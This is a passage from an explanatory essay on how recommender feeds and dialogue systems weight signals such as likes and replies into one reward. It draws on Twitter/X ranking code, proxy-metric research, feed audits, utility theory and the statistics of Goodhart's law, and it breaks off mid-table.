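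Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, along with weights for ten kinds of behaviour. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answers was worth 75. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, gives updated weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Either Twitter halved the weight on replies, or the early reports mistook 27 likes for 27 retweets.

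X released the code for a rebuilt feed in January 2026. xAI's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. In August 2026, X published a much larger part of its code, including the parameters that weight the signals, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reposted in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

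*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The reply weight rises to 20 if the post is original and the user and its author follow each other.

| Reply weight | Where it comes from | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypothetical | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| 5 | X, August 2026 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
| 13.5 | Twitter, 2023, updated list | 0.118 | 0.285 |
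| 20 | X, August 2026, mutual follows | 0.150 | 0.415 |
| 27 | Twitter, 2023, early reports | 0.185 | 0.555 |

The complaint about train fares ranks first under every published weight. One extra percentage point of reply probability makes up for 10 points of like probability when the reply weight is 5, and for 27 points when it is 13.5.

A signal with a large weight can still have little influence if the action is rare. If the average post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, weights of 0.5 and 5 make the two signals contribute equally on average. The August code lists an action's rarity as one reason for a large weight. PARADISE dealt with the same problem by converting every signal to a Z score.

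Rarity also explains the weight on reports, which is −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula multiplies weights by predicted probabilities and never counts the reports or likes a post has received. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. A hundred people who agree to report a post do not subtract a hundred penalties from its score, although their reports could still affect moderation or the data used to train the model.

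Even a very small probability of a report can change the ranking. With a reply weight of 5, post B leads post A by 0.04, but it would lose that lead if its predicted chance of being reported exceeded A's by about 1 in 5,850. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004 to a post's score, so A would also catch up if its predicted viewing time were ten seconds longer.

The feed adjusts the weighted sums before ranking posts. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, so that one person doesn't fill the screen. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If B is the second post by its author, its score falls from 0.115 to 0.072 and the sunset comes first. These multipliers are also hand-written, but they aren't in the list of weights.

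Even the complete formula reveals little about what people see, because the probabilities come from a model trained on user behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that data matters much more than code. Models that use different algorithms but the same training data will usually behave more alike than models that use the same algorithm but different data. Outsiders also can't tell from published code whether the live site uses the same settings.

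### Learning weights from past experiments

Employees who set weights by judgement, surveys and A/B tests can't test every combination. Ten signals with five possible weights each give nearly ten million combinations, and each test needs enough users to detect a difference.

A/B tests also need a measure of success. Companies often care most about a long-term outcome, sometimes called the *north star*, such as how often people visit. This outcome changes slowly and varies a lot between users, so a two-week test may not detect an effect on it. Analysts so use signals that respond faster as proxies, and must decide how much weight to give each one.

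Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, calculate these weights from a company's earlier A/B tests. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation, across experiments, between the effect measured on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = (correlation between the true effects) / √(1 + noise ratio)

The noise ratio is the variance of the measurement error in the experiment divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. A proxy can be poor because it moves differently from the long-term outcome or because the experiment can't measure it precisely. Adding users to the experiment reduces the measurement error but doesn't change the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome.

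Here is an invented comparison between clicks, which are plentiful, and a satisfaction survey that few people answer:

| Proxy | Correlation between true effects | Noise ratio, small test | Quality, small test | Quality with 20 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Survey | 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test and the survey is better in the large one, so the best weights depend on the size of the experiment. A designer who combines several proxies should give more weight to the precise ones in a small test and to the well-aligned ones in a large test.

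The calculation for a combined metric is the same as one investors use to balance a portfolio's return against its risk. Just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that rise and fall together, the method avoids giving large weights to both proxies when two carry the same information.

This method compares changes that the company made for randomly chosen groups of users, whereas a PARADISE regression compares dialogues. It therefore tests whether the changes that raised a proxy also raised the long-term outcome.

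Earlier tests contain noise too. If one group happens to include more heavy users, both its clicks and its visits will be higher, even if the change being tested had no effect. An analyst comparing the raw results would take this coincidence as evidence that more clicks lead to more visits. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate the true effects from this noise before calculating the weights.

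They applied the method to 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommender system and report that the resulting metrics compared favourably with several alternatives. A platform would use these metrics to decide which version of a product wins a test, not to rank posts, but it could use them to choose between two sets of ranking weights.

The method assumes that effects in a new experiment come from the same distribution as those in earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this assumption strong, but found no significant evidence against it in their data. It could still fail when a designer tries something new. Suppose most past changes raised clicks by making recommendations more relevant, and visits rose as well. A new version that raises clicks with misleading headlines would get a good score from the old weights, even if it drove users away.

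*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) considers experiments large enough to measure the long-term outcome directly. It gives weight to both the proxy and the outcome instead of switching from one to the other at some threshold. The proxy gets more weight if the true effects on it have tended to follow those on the long-term outcome. A company with an excellent proxy can also run many small experiments instead of a few large ones.

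All of these calculations assume that the long-term outcome has already been chosen. If that outcome is the number of visits, the weights will favour whatever brings people back, whether or not they are satisfied.

### Value, noise and gaming

*Choosing the Right Weights*, by Milli and colleagues, starts from an item's value to the user, defined as what the user would think of it on reflection. It compares signals on three properties. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely the user is to perform an action on a more valuable item than on a less valuable one. A like, for example, is more value-faithful than a click. *Variance* is how noisy the model's predictions of the action are, and *strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for content creators to manipulate the action.

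Their model has one user and two producers, each with one item. The user benefits if the more valuable item comes first. If the errors in the predictions are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best weight for each signal is proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance

In a hypothetical example with two signals, clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1. A thumbs-up has a value-faithfulness of 3, but users give so few that the variance of its predictions is 6. The best weights are then in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so clicks get twice the weight even though they are a less faithful measure of value.

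| Weights | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Clicks only | 76% |
| Thumbs-up only | 81% |
| In proportion to value-faithfulness (1 to 3) | 83% |
| Value-faithfulness divided by variance (2 to 1) | 87% |

This gives platforms a legitimate reason to rely on plentiful behavioural data. Netflix moved from ratings towards viewing data because it had much more of the latter. But the argument only justifies using clicks to predict value more accurately. To do that, the platform needs an estimate of how well clicks reflect value, which it can't get from the clicks themselves.

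Producers can also learn what the feed rewards. A publisher can write a misleading headline to get more clicks without improving the article. YouTube gave less weight to views and more to likes and dislikes partly to discourage this.

In the model, producers put effort into raising each signal until more effort would no longer be worthwhile. Both producers make the same effort, so the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. The user is no worse off, and the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy the signals are to manipulate. The producers are worse off, because each spends effort only to keep up with the other. Weights that suit producers therefore favour signals that are hard to manipulate.

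The result for users assumes that the effort is equally hard for all producers and doesn't change the value of their items. Neither assumption seems likely to hold in general. A newspaper with standards may find it harder to publish clickbait than a page that exists only to attract clicks does, so the less scrupulous producer would move up the feed. Producers may also change the content itself in ways that leave users with worse items to choose from, however well the feed ranks them.

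### Facebook's reactions

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, including love, wow and angry, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. If the score counted only likes and angry reactions, a post with a 3% chance of an angry reaction would score higher than one with a 14% chance of a like.

According to the leaked documents that Milli and colleagues cite, the company had evidence linking the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. An angry reaction is also hard to interpret. The user may be glad to have learned about an injustice or may wish they had never seen the post, but the reaction gets the same weight in both cases.

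In 2018, Facebook changed its weights again as part of a move to a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the news and entertainment site BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive content spread and so encouraging people to produce it. According to a leaked document, political parties in the EU felt the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook" and led them towards more extreme positions.

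These complaints suggest that producers change what they make when the weights change, which the two-producer model leaves out. They are weaker evidence of how much producers did so. Peretti's business depended on the feed, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigns. Comparing what the parties posted before and after the weights changed would be a better test.

Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data on roughly 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They looked at six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. For each month of 2017, they calculated weights from the previous month's data and used them to rank the links with at least 100,000 views. They compared three sets of weights: Facebook's own (1 for a like and 5 for each of the others), weights based only on value-faithfulness, and weights that also accounted for variance.

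The third set of weights produced the most value for users, and its top links contained less misinformation and came from better sources than those from the other two sets. This is encouraging because neither misinformation nor source quality was used to set the weights.

The result for user value is much less informative. Nobody asked the users what they valued, so Milli and colleagues assumed that a love reaction showed one unit of value and rated the other reactions by how strongly they correlated with love. But a reader who values a sober report about a war will probably not react to it with love. The experiment also re-ranked old links in the same order for everyone, so it can't show how users or publishers would have responded. Milli and colleagues present their definition of value as an illustration and suggest that a platform could use surveys instead.

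### An audit of Twitter's feed

A second team led by Milli surveyed 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

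Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, what emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

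| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

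All these differences were statistically significant. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results for tweet content were similar when GPT-4 labeled the tweets.

People wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement makes a feed worse than not ranking it. But that is a small improvement for so much prediction, since a chronological list isn't selected for quality. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. People wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the most recent ones from the accounts they followed.

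The audit tested the whole algorithm, so it can't isolate the effect of any one weight. To learn whether lowering the weight on replies would have made the feed less angry, researchers would have to run an experiment with different weights. The algorithm also influences the chronological list. If people write angrier tweets because the feed rewards them, those tweets appear in both lists and the comparison underestimates the algorithm's effect.

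The study's sample and method also limit its findings. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They judged about twenty tweets one by one, which differs from scrolling past them. A change in feeling right after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political hostility.

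The problem may lie in engagement itself as well as in the weights. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X. It describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and attributes the feed's misalignment to tensions between values in what people engage with. If so, raising the weight on replies and lowering the weight on likes would still leave the feed relying on an imperfect proxy.

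### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the Twitter survey to build an alternative feed for each participant. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the original twenty or so. Compared with Twitter's feed, this version had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisanship and hostility.

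However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Compared with Twitter's feed, this feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side. A feed whose individual tweets satisfy people better may therefore show them less of what their opponents think.

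The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this drawback. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. The scores had only three possible values, so many tweets tied, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed had much less hostile content and no longer increased exposure to the reader's own side.

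This adjustment introduces a goal that users hadn't asked for. A designer who thinks people should hear from their opponents has to use judgement to add that preference as another hand-written term in the reward.

A real platform doesn't have a survey answer for every tweet. It would need to predict the missing answers from those of the few people who respond, and could then add the prediction to the weighted sum. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can improve retention. Their testimony is useful because they have seen the experiments, but a designer can't learn from it how large the improvement is or how much weight to give the survey prediction.

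There is also some evidence that a less hostile feed need not reduce engagement. Milli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that were very hostile to political opponents lower in people's Twitter feeds. Users liked and shared posts as much as before. But time on the site matters more than likes and shares to a company that sells advertising, and if a platform found that satisfaction and time spent conflicted, it would still have to decide how many minutes to give up.

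## When a weighted sum can represent what a user wants

PARADISE, the Cambridge restaurant service and the feed on X get their weights in different ways, but all three add up signals using fixed weights. An extra turn, or a given increase in the probability of a reply, changes the score by a fixed amount whatever else happens in the interaction. If a user's preferences don't work like that, even the best weights will rank some interactions in the wrong order.

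### Additive independence

*Additive independence* is the condition that lets Walker and colleagues add task success and dialogue costs. An *attribute* is anything about an outcome that matters to the user, such as whether the answer is correct. Attributes are additively independent if the user's choice between two gambles depends only on the probabilities for each attribute separately, not on which attributes occur together. Walker and colleagues cite a decision theory textbook by Keeney and Raiffa for this condition. The textbook first circulated as a manuscript, Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975).

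Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example of preferences that a weighted sum can't represent. A person's utility is 5 if they are healthy and wealthy, 2 if they are only healthy, 1 if they are only wealthy and 0 if they are neither. One gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely, so its expected utility is 2. Another gives an even chance of both or neither, so its expected utility is 2.5. Both gambles give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but this person prefers the second because having both is worth more to them than the sum of having each alone.

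Utility is a sum of one function per attribute exactly when additive independence holds. Suppose a user is indifferent between an even chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) and an even chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y). The two gambles then have the same expected utility, so

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y)

Setting u(x₀, y₀) to zero gives u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), the sum of a function of x and a function of y. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* derives the sum this way from indifference between gambles, and notes that most of the rating procedures it discusses rely on independence, often implicitly.

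Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so a reward that ranks guaranteed outcomes correctly can still rank gambles incorrectly. Suppose satisfaction is the product xy. The sum log x + log y ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order. But an even chance of (1, 1) or (8, 1) gives an expected satisfaction of 4.5, compared with 4 for a guaranteed (4, 1). The expected sum of logarithms is lower for the gamble, at 1.04 compared with 1.39.

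In a footnote, Walker and colleagues write that success and costs appear to be "utility independent and additive independent". They add that satisfaction data from later experiments might "indicate otherwise", and that a designer might then have to transform the data, rework the model or add interaction terms.

A sum with constant weights requires additive independence, and it also requires the value of each signal to be linear. A sum of functions allows curves, like the one Rieser and Lemon used to score a list of songs, which peaked at about 15 songs. At a constant 1 point per turn, the thirtieth turn of a dialogue loses as much as the third. No constant weight on turns can represent callers who don't mind three turns but hate thirty.

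### When one attribute depends on another

Politeness adds some value to a correct answer but very little to a wrong one. Suppose a user values a correct but curt answer at 8, a correct and polite one at 10, and any wrong answer at 0. The weight on politeness should be 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, but a weighted sum has only one weight for politeness, so a regression fits an average. If 90% of the answers in the data are correct and, independently, half are polite, the best-fitting weights are 1.8 for politeness and 9 for correctness.

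The designer then uses this sum on harder questions, where the assistant is always curt and gets only 20% right. Two improvements are possible:

| Change | Gain in the weighted sum | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Make every answer polite | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Raise accuracy from 20% to 30% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The sum rewards politeness more than accuracy, although accuracy would do the user twice as much good. The user's preferences have not changed, but the weight on politeness was an average over mostly correct answers, so it no longer fits when most answers are wrong.

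Data often lack the combinations of signals that would reveal an interaction. In the invented PARADISE timetable data, every unsuccessful dialogue had at least 18 repair utterances, so there are no ratings of quick failures. The fitted equation predicts a satisfaction of about 3.7 out of 6 for a call with no repairs and only one of the four details right, but 3.1 for a call with all four right after 20 repairs. A caller sent to the wrong city would probably rank those calls the other way, but the data contain no ratings that contradict the equation's ranking.

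Ratings can also hide an interaction, because users who don't notice that an answer is wrong will enjoy its politeness as much as ever.

### A compromise no weights select

Someone asks a travel assistant for a hotel that is cheap and near the station. The assistant can recommend one of three, which it scores from 0 to 1 on each attribute:

| Hotel | Cheapness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Out of town | 1 | 0 |
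| At the station | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-priced, a short walk away | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With positive weights a and b, the hotels score a, b and 0.45(a + b). The larger of a and b is at least half of a + b, so one of the first two hotels always scores higher than the mid-priced one. But a user who judges a hotel by its worse attribute would score them 0, 0 and 0.45, and choose the mid-priced one.

The mid-priced hotel is on the *Pareto front*, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one attribute and at least as good on the rest. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours options where the front curves inwards. Changing the weights moves the choice from one extreme to the other and skips the options in between.

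Adding can still work in this example if the designer takes the square root of each score first. The extremes still total 1, but the mid-priced hotel totals 1.34 and wins. The square root gives less credit for each further improvement, so a high score on one thing no longer makes up for a zero on the other.

An assistant could instead recommend one of the two extremes at random, each half the time. The average scores would then be 0.5 for cheapness and 0.5 for closeness, better than the mid-priced hotel on both. This makes sense when a user's experiences add up, as in a news feed that shows serious articles on some days and funny ones on others. But the traveller books one hotel, which will be either far from the station or expensive. Someone who judges a hotel by its worse attribute would score either one 0, so their average over many sessions is also 0, even though the worse of the two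 average scores is 0.5.

Maximizing a weighted sum wouldn't reliably select the random mixture either. With equal weights, the mixture and the extremes get the same score, and with any other positive weights, the same extreme scores highest every time.

### Users who want opposite things

Suppose half of a service's users gain 1 point from every extra minute of a session and the other half lose 1 point. The average weight on session length is zero, which is wrong for every user. If the service can add up to ten minutes but must add the same amount for everyone, the average gain is zero whatever amount it chooses. If it instead adds ten minutes only for the users who want them, those users gain 10 points each and the rest are unaffected, so the average gain is 5.

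In a regression on everyone's ratings, session length would probably have no significant effect. A designer following PARADISE would drop it from the equation and might conclude that users don't care how long a session takes.

With a 60–40 split, the average weight would be 0.2, and the service would lengthen every session, which would make things worse for 40% of its users. The average also treats one person's rating point as equal to another's, which is doubtful when people use rating scales as differently as Wang and colleagues found.

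Some decisions force everyone to accept the same outcome. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* describes environmental problems as usually involving several individuals or groups with very different preferences. A region can't build a different power station for each of them. An assistant can give each user a different reply, so averaging users' preferences is harder to justify, though the same person may also want different things on different days.

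### Remedies and what they cost

An interaction term adds the product of two signals to the sum, with its own weight. In the politeness example, 8 × correct + 2 × correct × polite reproduces the user's values exactly. But there can be many possible terms. Hajdinjak and Mihelič considered 25 signals for their weather service, which form 300 pairs. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, says fitted weights may need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases. The 25 signals and 300 pairs together would therefore require about 4,900 to 6,500 rated dialogues. If larger groups of signals can also interact, the number of terms grows exponentially.

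The designer can rule most of these out by judgement. Bacchus and Grove study *conditional additive independence*, in which two attributes are additively independent once a third is fixed. Suppose correctness affects how much a user values politeness and speed, but neither of those affects how much the user values the other. The utility is then f(politeness, correctness) + g(speed, correctness). With five levels per attribute, the designer has to fill in two tables of 25 values instead of one of 125. This works only if the designer is right about which attributes interact.

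Multiplying the attributes also prevents one from making up for the complete absence of another. The mid-priced hotel would score 0.2, and each of the extremes would score 0. Bacchus and Grove report that utility must be either a sum or a product if preferences about any group of attributes never depend on the levels of the others. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* treats the sum as a special case of more general forms, and discusses using these forms as approximations when their assumptions fail. But a product needs a meaningful zero for every attribute. Wrongly measuring one attribute as zero makes the whole score zero, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

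A designer can instead set a threshold, such as at least 0.4 on both attributes, which only the mid-priced hotel passes. Someone has to choose the number, and a hotel scoring 0.39 is then no better than one scoring 0. Similarly, a designer can maximise one attribute while constraining another to stay above some level. The constraint has to apply to each session, because a system could meet a required average closeness of at least 0.4 by alternating between the extremes.

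A small enough weight sometimes works like a constraint. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the accuracy of their final answer plus 0.25 times their progress in finding the right material. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so a completely correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The bonus also separates attempts whose answers are equally accurate, which would otherwise give the algorithm nothing to learn from. Among partly correct answers, retrieval progress can still make up for lower accuracy. An answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and full retrieval progress gets 0.85, more than one with an accuracy of 0.8 and no retrieval progress.

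Separate weights for each user solve the problem of opposite preferences if there are enough ratings. At 15 ratings per predictor, a reward with four signals would need 60 ratings from each user. At the rate Kuaishou receives answers, that would take more than 600,000 video views. Grouping similar users reduces the number of ratings needed from each person but again averages some differing preferences together. A setting for short or long replies needs no ratings, but users have to find it and know what they want.

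### Why crude sums predict well

Dawes collected strong evidence that weighted sums often work despite these objections. In one study, researchers used a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college to predict the ratings that psychology students at the University of Oregon would later get from their teachers. Standardising these three measures and adding them with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. Fitted weights gave 0.38 on students not used in the fitting. The admissions committee's ratings gave 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings.

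Here are four of the comparisons Dawes reports:

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and grayness. Every term in this formula is an interaction between two features, yet a plain sum reproduced the values almost perfectly.

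Dawes explains that linear models work when higher values of each variable go with higher values of the outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. People are good at choosing such variables but poor at combining them, so it helps to combine them with a simple formula. The exact weights often matter little. If X and Y are standardised and uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

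Dawes found that satisfaction with a marriage could be estimated by subtracting the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. Among 42 couples, the result was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and for only two of the 30 happy ones. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story and warns that couples should be asked about their happiness before they count their fights, because counting can change the answer, and one woman filed for divorce after doing so.

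This is a good reason to use a weighted sum when ratings are scarce. Dawes recommends one even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which variables predict it. But a designer often doesn't know whether signals such as session length do.

Dawes's correlations also measure how well a formula predicts across a whole set of cases, while an interactive system has to pick one reply. A formula can have a high correlation overall and still make large errors among the options under consideration, although Dawes argues that correlation is appropriate for choices because it reflects rank. Suppose i, j and k vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Their sum then has a correlation of 0.96 with the ellipse formula. But the sum gives the same score to (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), whose true values are 0 and ⅓, so a system could not use it to choose between them.

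The weights matter more when attributes trade off against each other, as they do among the options on a Pareto front. Dawes says the agreement between different weightings seems to hold as long as the variables aren't negatively correlated. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, but it falls to zero when the correlation between X and Y is −0.8.

Dawes's own example of a public decision shows when the choice of weights matters and when it doesn't. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted new ammunition, and policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. They found one that was better on every count than the bullet then in use, and the city council accepted it. Any positive weights would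 have ranked it above the old bullet. They would also have chosen one of the only eight bullets on the Pareto front, but which one could depend on the weights.

### Whether one number is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether any single number can represent a goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence. They wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and argued that methods for several objectives solve special cases of a general problem.

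Vamplew and colleagues reply that a list of rewards is more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They also object that weighted sums can't reach every good compromise. The second objection is correct, but it is a problem with weighted sums more than with single-number rewards. For example, a reward equal to the lower of a hotel's two scores is a single number, and it selects the mid-priced hotel.

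Some preferences can't be represented by a single numerical score. A user might always want the more accurate answer and care about speed only to break exact ties, which is a *lexicographic* preference. If answers are either right or wrong, a small bonus for speed represents this preference perfectly. If accuracy and speed can each take any value in a range, no numerical score can represent it. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval on the number line to rank the speeds within it, and the line can't fit that many separate intervals.

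Rewards given at each step add another restriction. Suppose a user asks for two distances and wants both in the same unit, either kilometres or miles. If each reward depends only on the current question and reply, the two consistent sessions have the same combined reward as the two mixed ones. At least one mixed session must therefore score as high as one of the consistent sessions, or higher. This is the same equation as for additive independence, with replies in place of attributes.

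*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no reward of this kind can express, and gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a task can be expressed and, if so, construct the reward. For the distances, the designer can add the previously used units to the system's state. But a longer memory means more states to learn about, and ELVIS had enough training calls for only 18 states.

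Later work treats the reward hypothesis as true under certain conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out what goals must be like for it to hold, using the standard axioms of rational choice and one new axiom. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can't encode goals that allow incomparability or incommensurability, such as those of someone who neither prefers one of two outcomes nor considers them equal, or who thinks their privacy and their convenience have no common measure.

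A system that keeps a list of rewards still needs a way to rank possible replies, because it has to choose one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the list is useful in practice because the system can learn about each objective separately and adapt quickly if the user's priorities change. The feed on X already does part of this, since X can change the weights without retraining the model that predicts likes and replies. Behaviour over a whole conversation is harder to adapt, because the best first reply may depend on weights that the user hasn't yet revealed.

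## What happens when a mismatched reward is optimised

A proxy reward that tracks user satisfaction in past interactions may stop tracking it once an algorithm maximises the proxy. A designer who checks the proxy against logs sees only interactions that an earlier version of the system produced. The algorithm will search for exceptionally high scores, which may be rare in those logs or missing from them. The proxy can then keep rising while satisfaction falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

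### Picking the highest score

Suppose an interaction's proxy score is the user's satisfaction plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An interaction that scores 4 then has an expected satisfaction of 2, because satisfaction and error vary equally and each accounts, on average, for half of the score.

If an assistant drafts 100 replies and sends the one with the highest score, that score will average about 3.5 and the user's satisfaction about 1.8. Picking the most satisfying reply would give an average satisfaction of 2.5. The score overstates the user's satisfaction, but the user still gains from the selection, and would gain more if the assistant chose from 1,000 drafts.

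This result depends on large errors being extremely rare, which isn't true of every logged signal. If someone leaves a timetable open overnight, for example, the log shows a nine-hour visit. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). Satisfaction is normally distributed in both cases.

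| Proxy score | Expected satisfaction, normal error | Expected satisfaction, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 indicates lower expected satisfaction than a score of 4, because it almost certainly comes from one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a system accepts only interactions that score above a threshold, expected satisfaction returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises, so the benefit of selection disappears.

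The proof assumes four conditions. Satisfaction V and error X are independent, and V has a finite mean. X is *subexponential*, meaning that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be sufficiently lighter than that of X, in the sense that tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows, for some p > 1. Under these conditions, an error large enough to pass the threshold is about equally likely at any ordinary level of satisfaction, so passing it gives almost no information about V.

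Kwa and colleagues show that expected satisfaction rises without limit if the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential and satisfaction has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the error's tail is decisive. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

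### Errors that depend on the reply

Independence is a strong assumption, because a measure can be more accurate for some replies than for others. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and report that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. This can't be true of expected satisfaction under every kind of dependence, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, satisfaction is standard normal, and the proxy measures it exactly except when satisfaction is between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre interactions with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say expected satisfaction approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. Their distributions give a limit of 1, but expected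 satisfaction stops improving in either case.

A proxy that looks excellent in the logs can also fail because of a rare reply. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Each has a true acceptability q and a spurious score s, and the reward is the weighted sum 0.6q + 0.4s.

| Reply | Share of the logs | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
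|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
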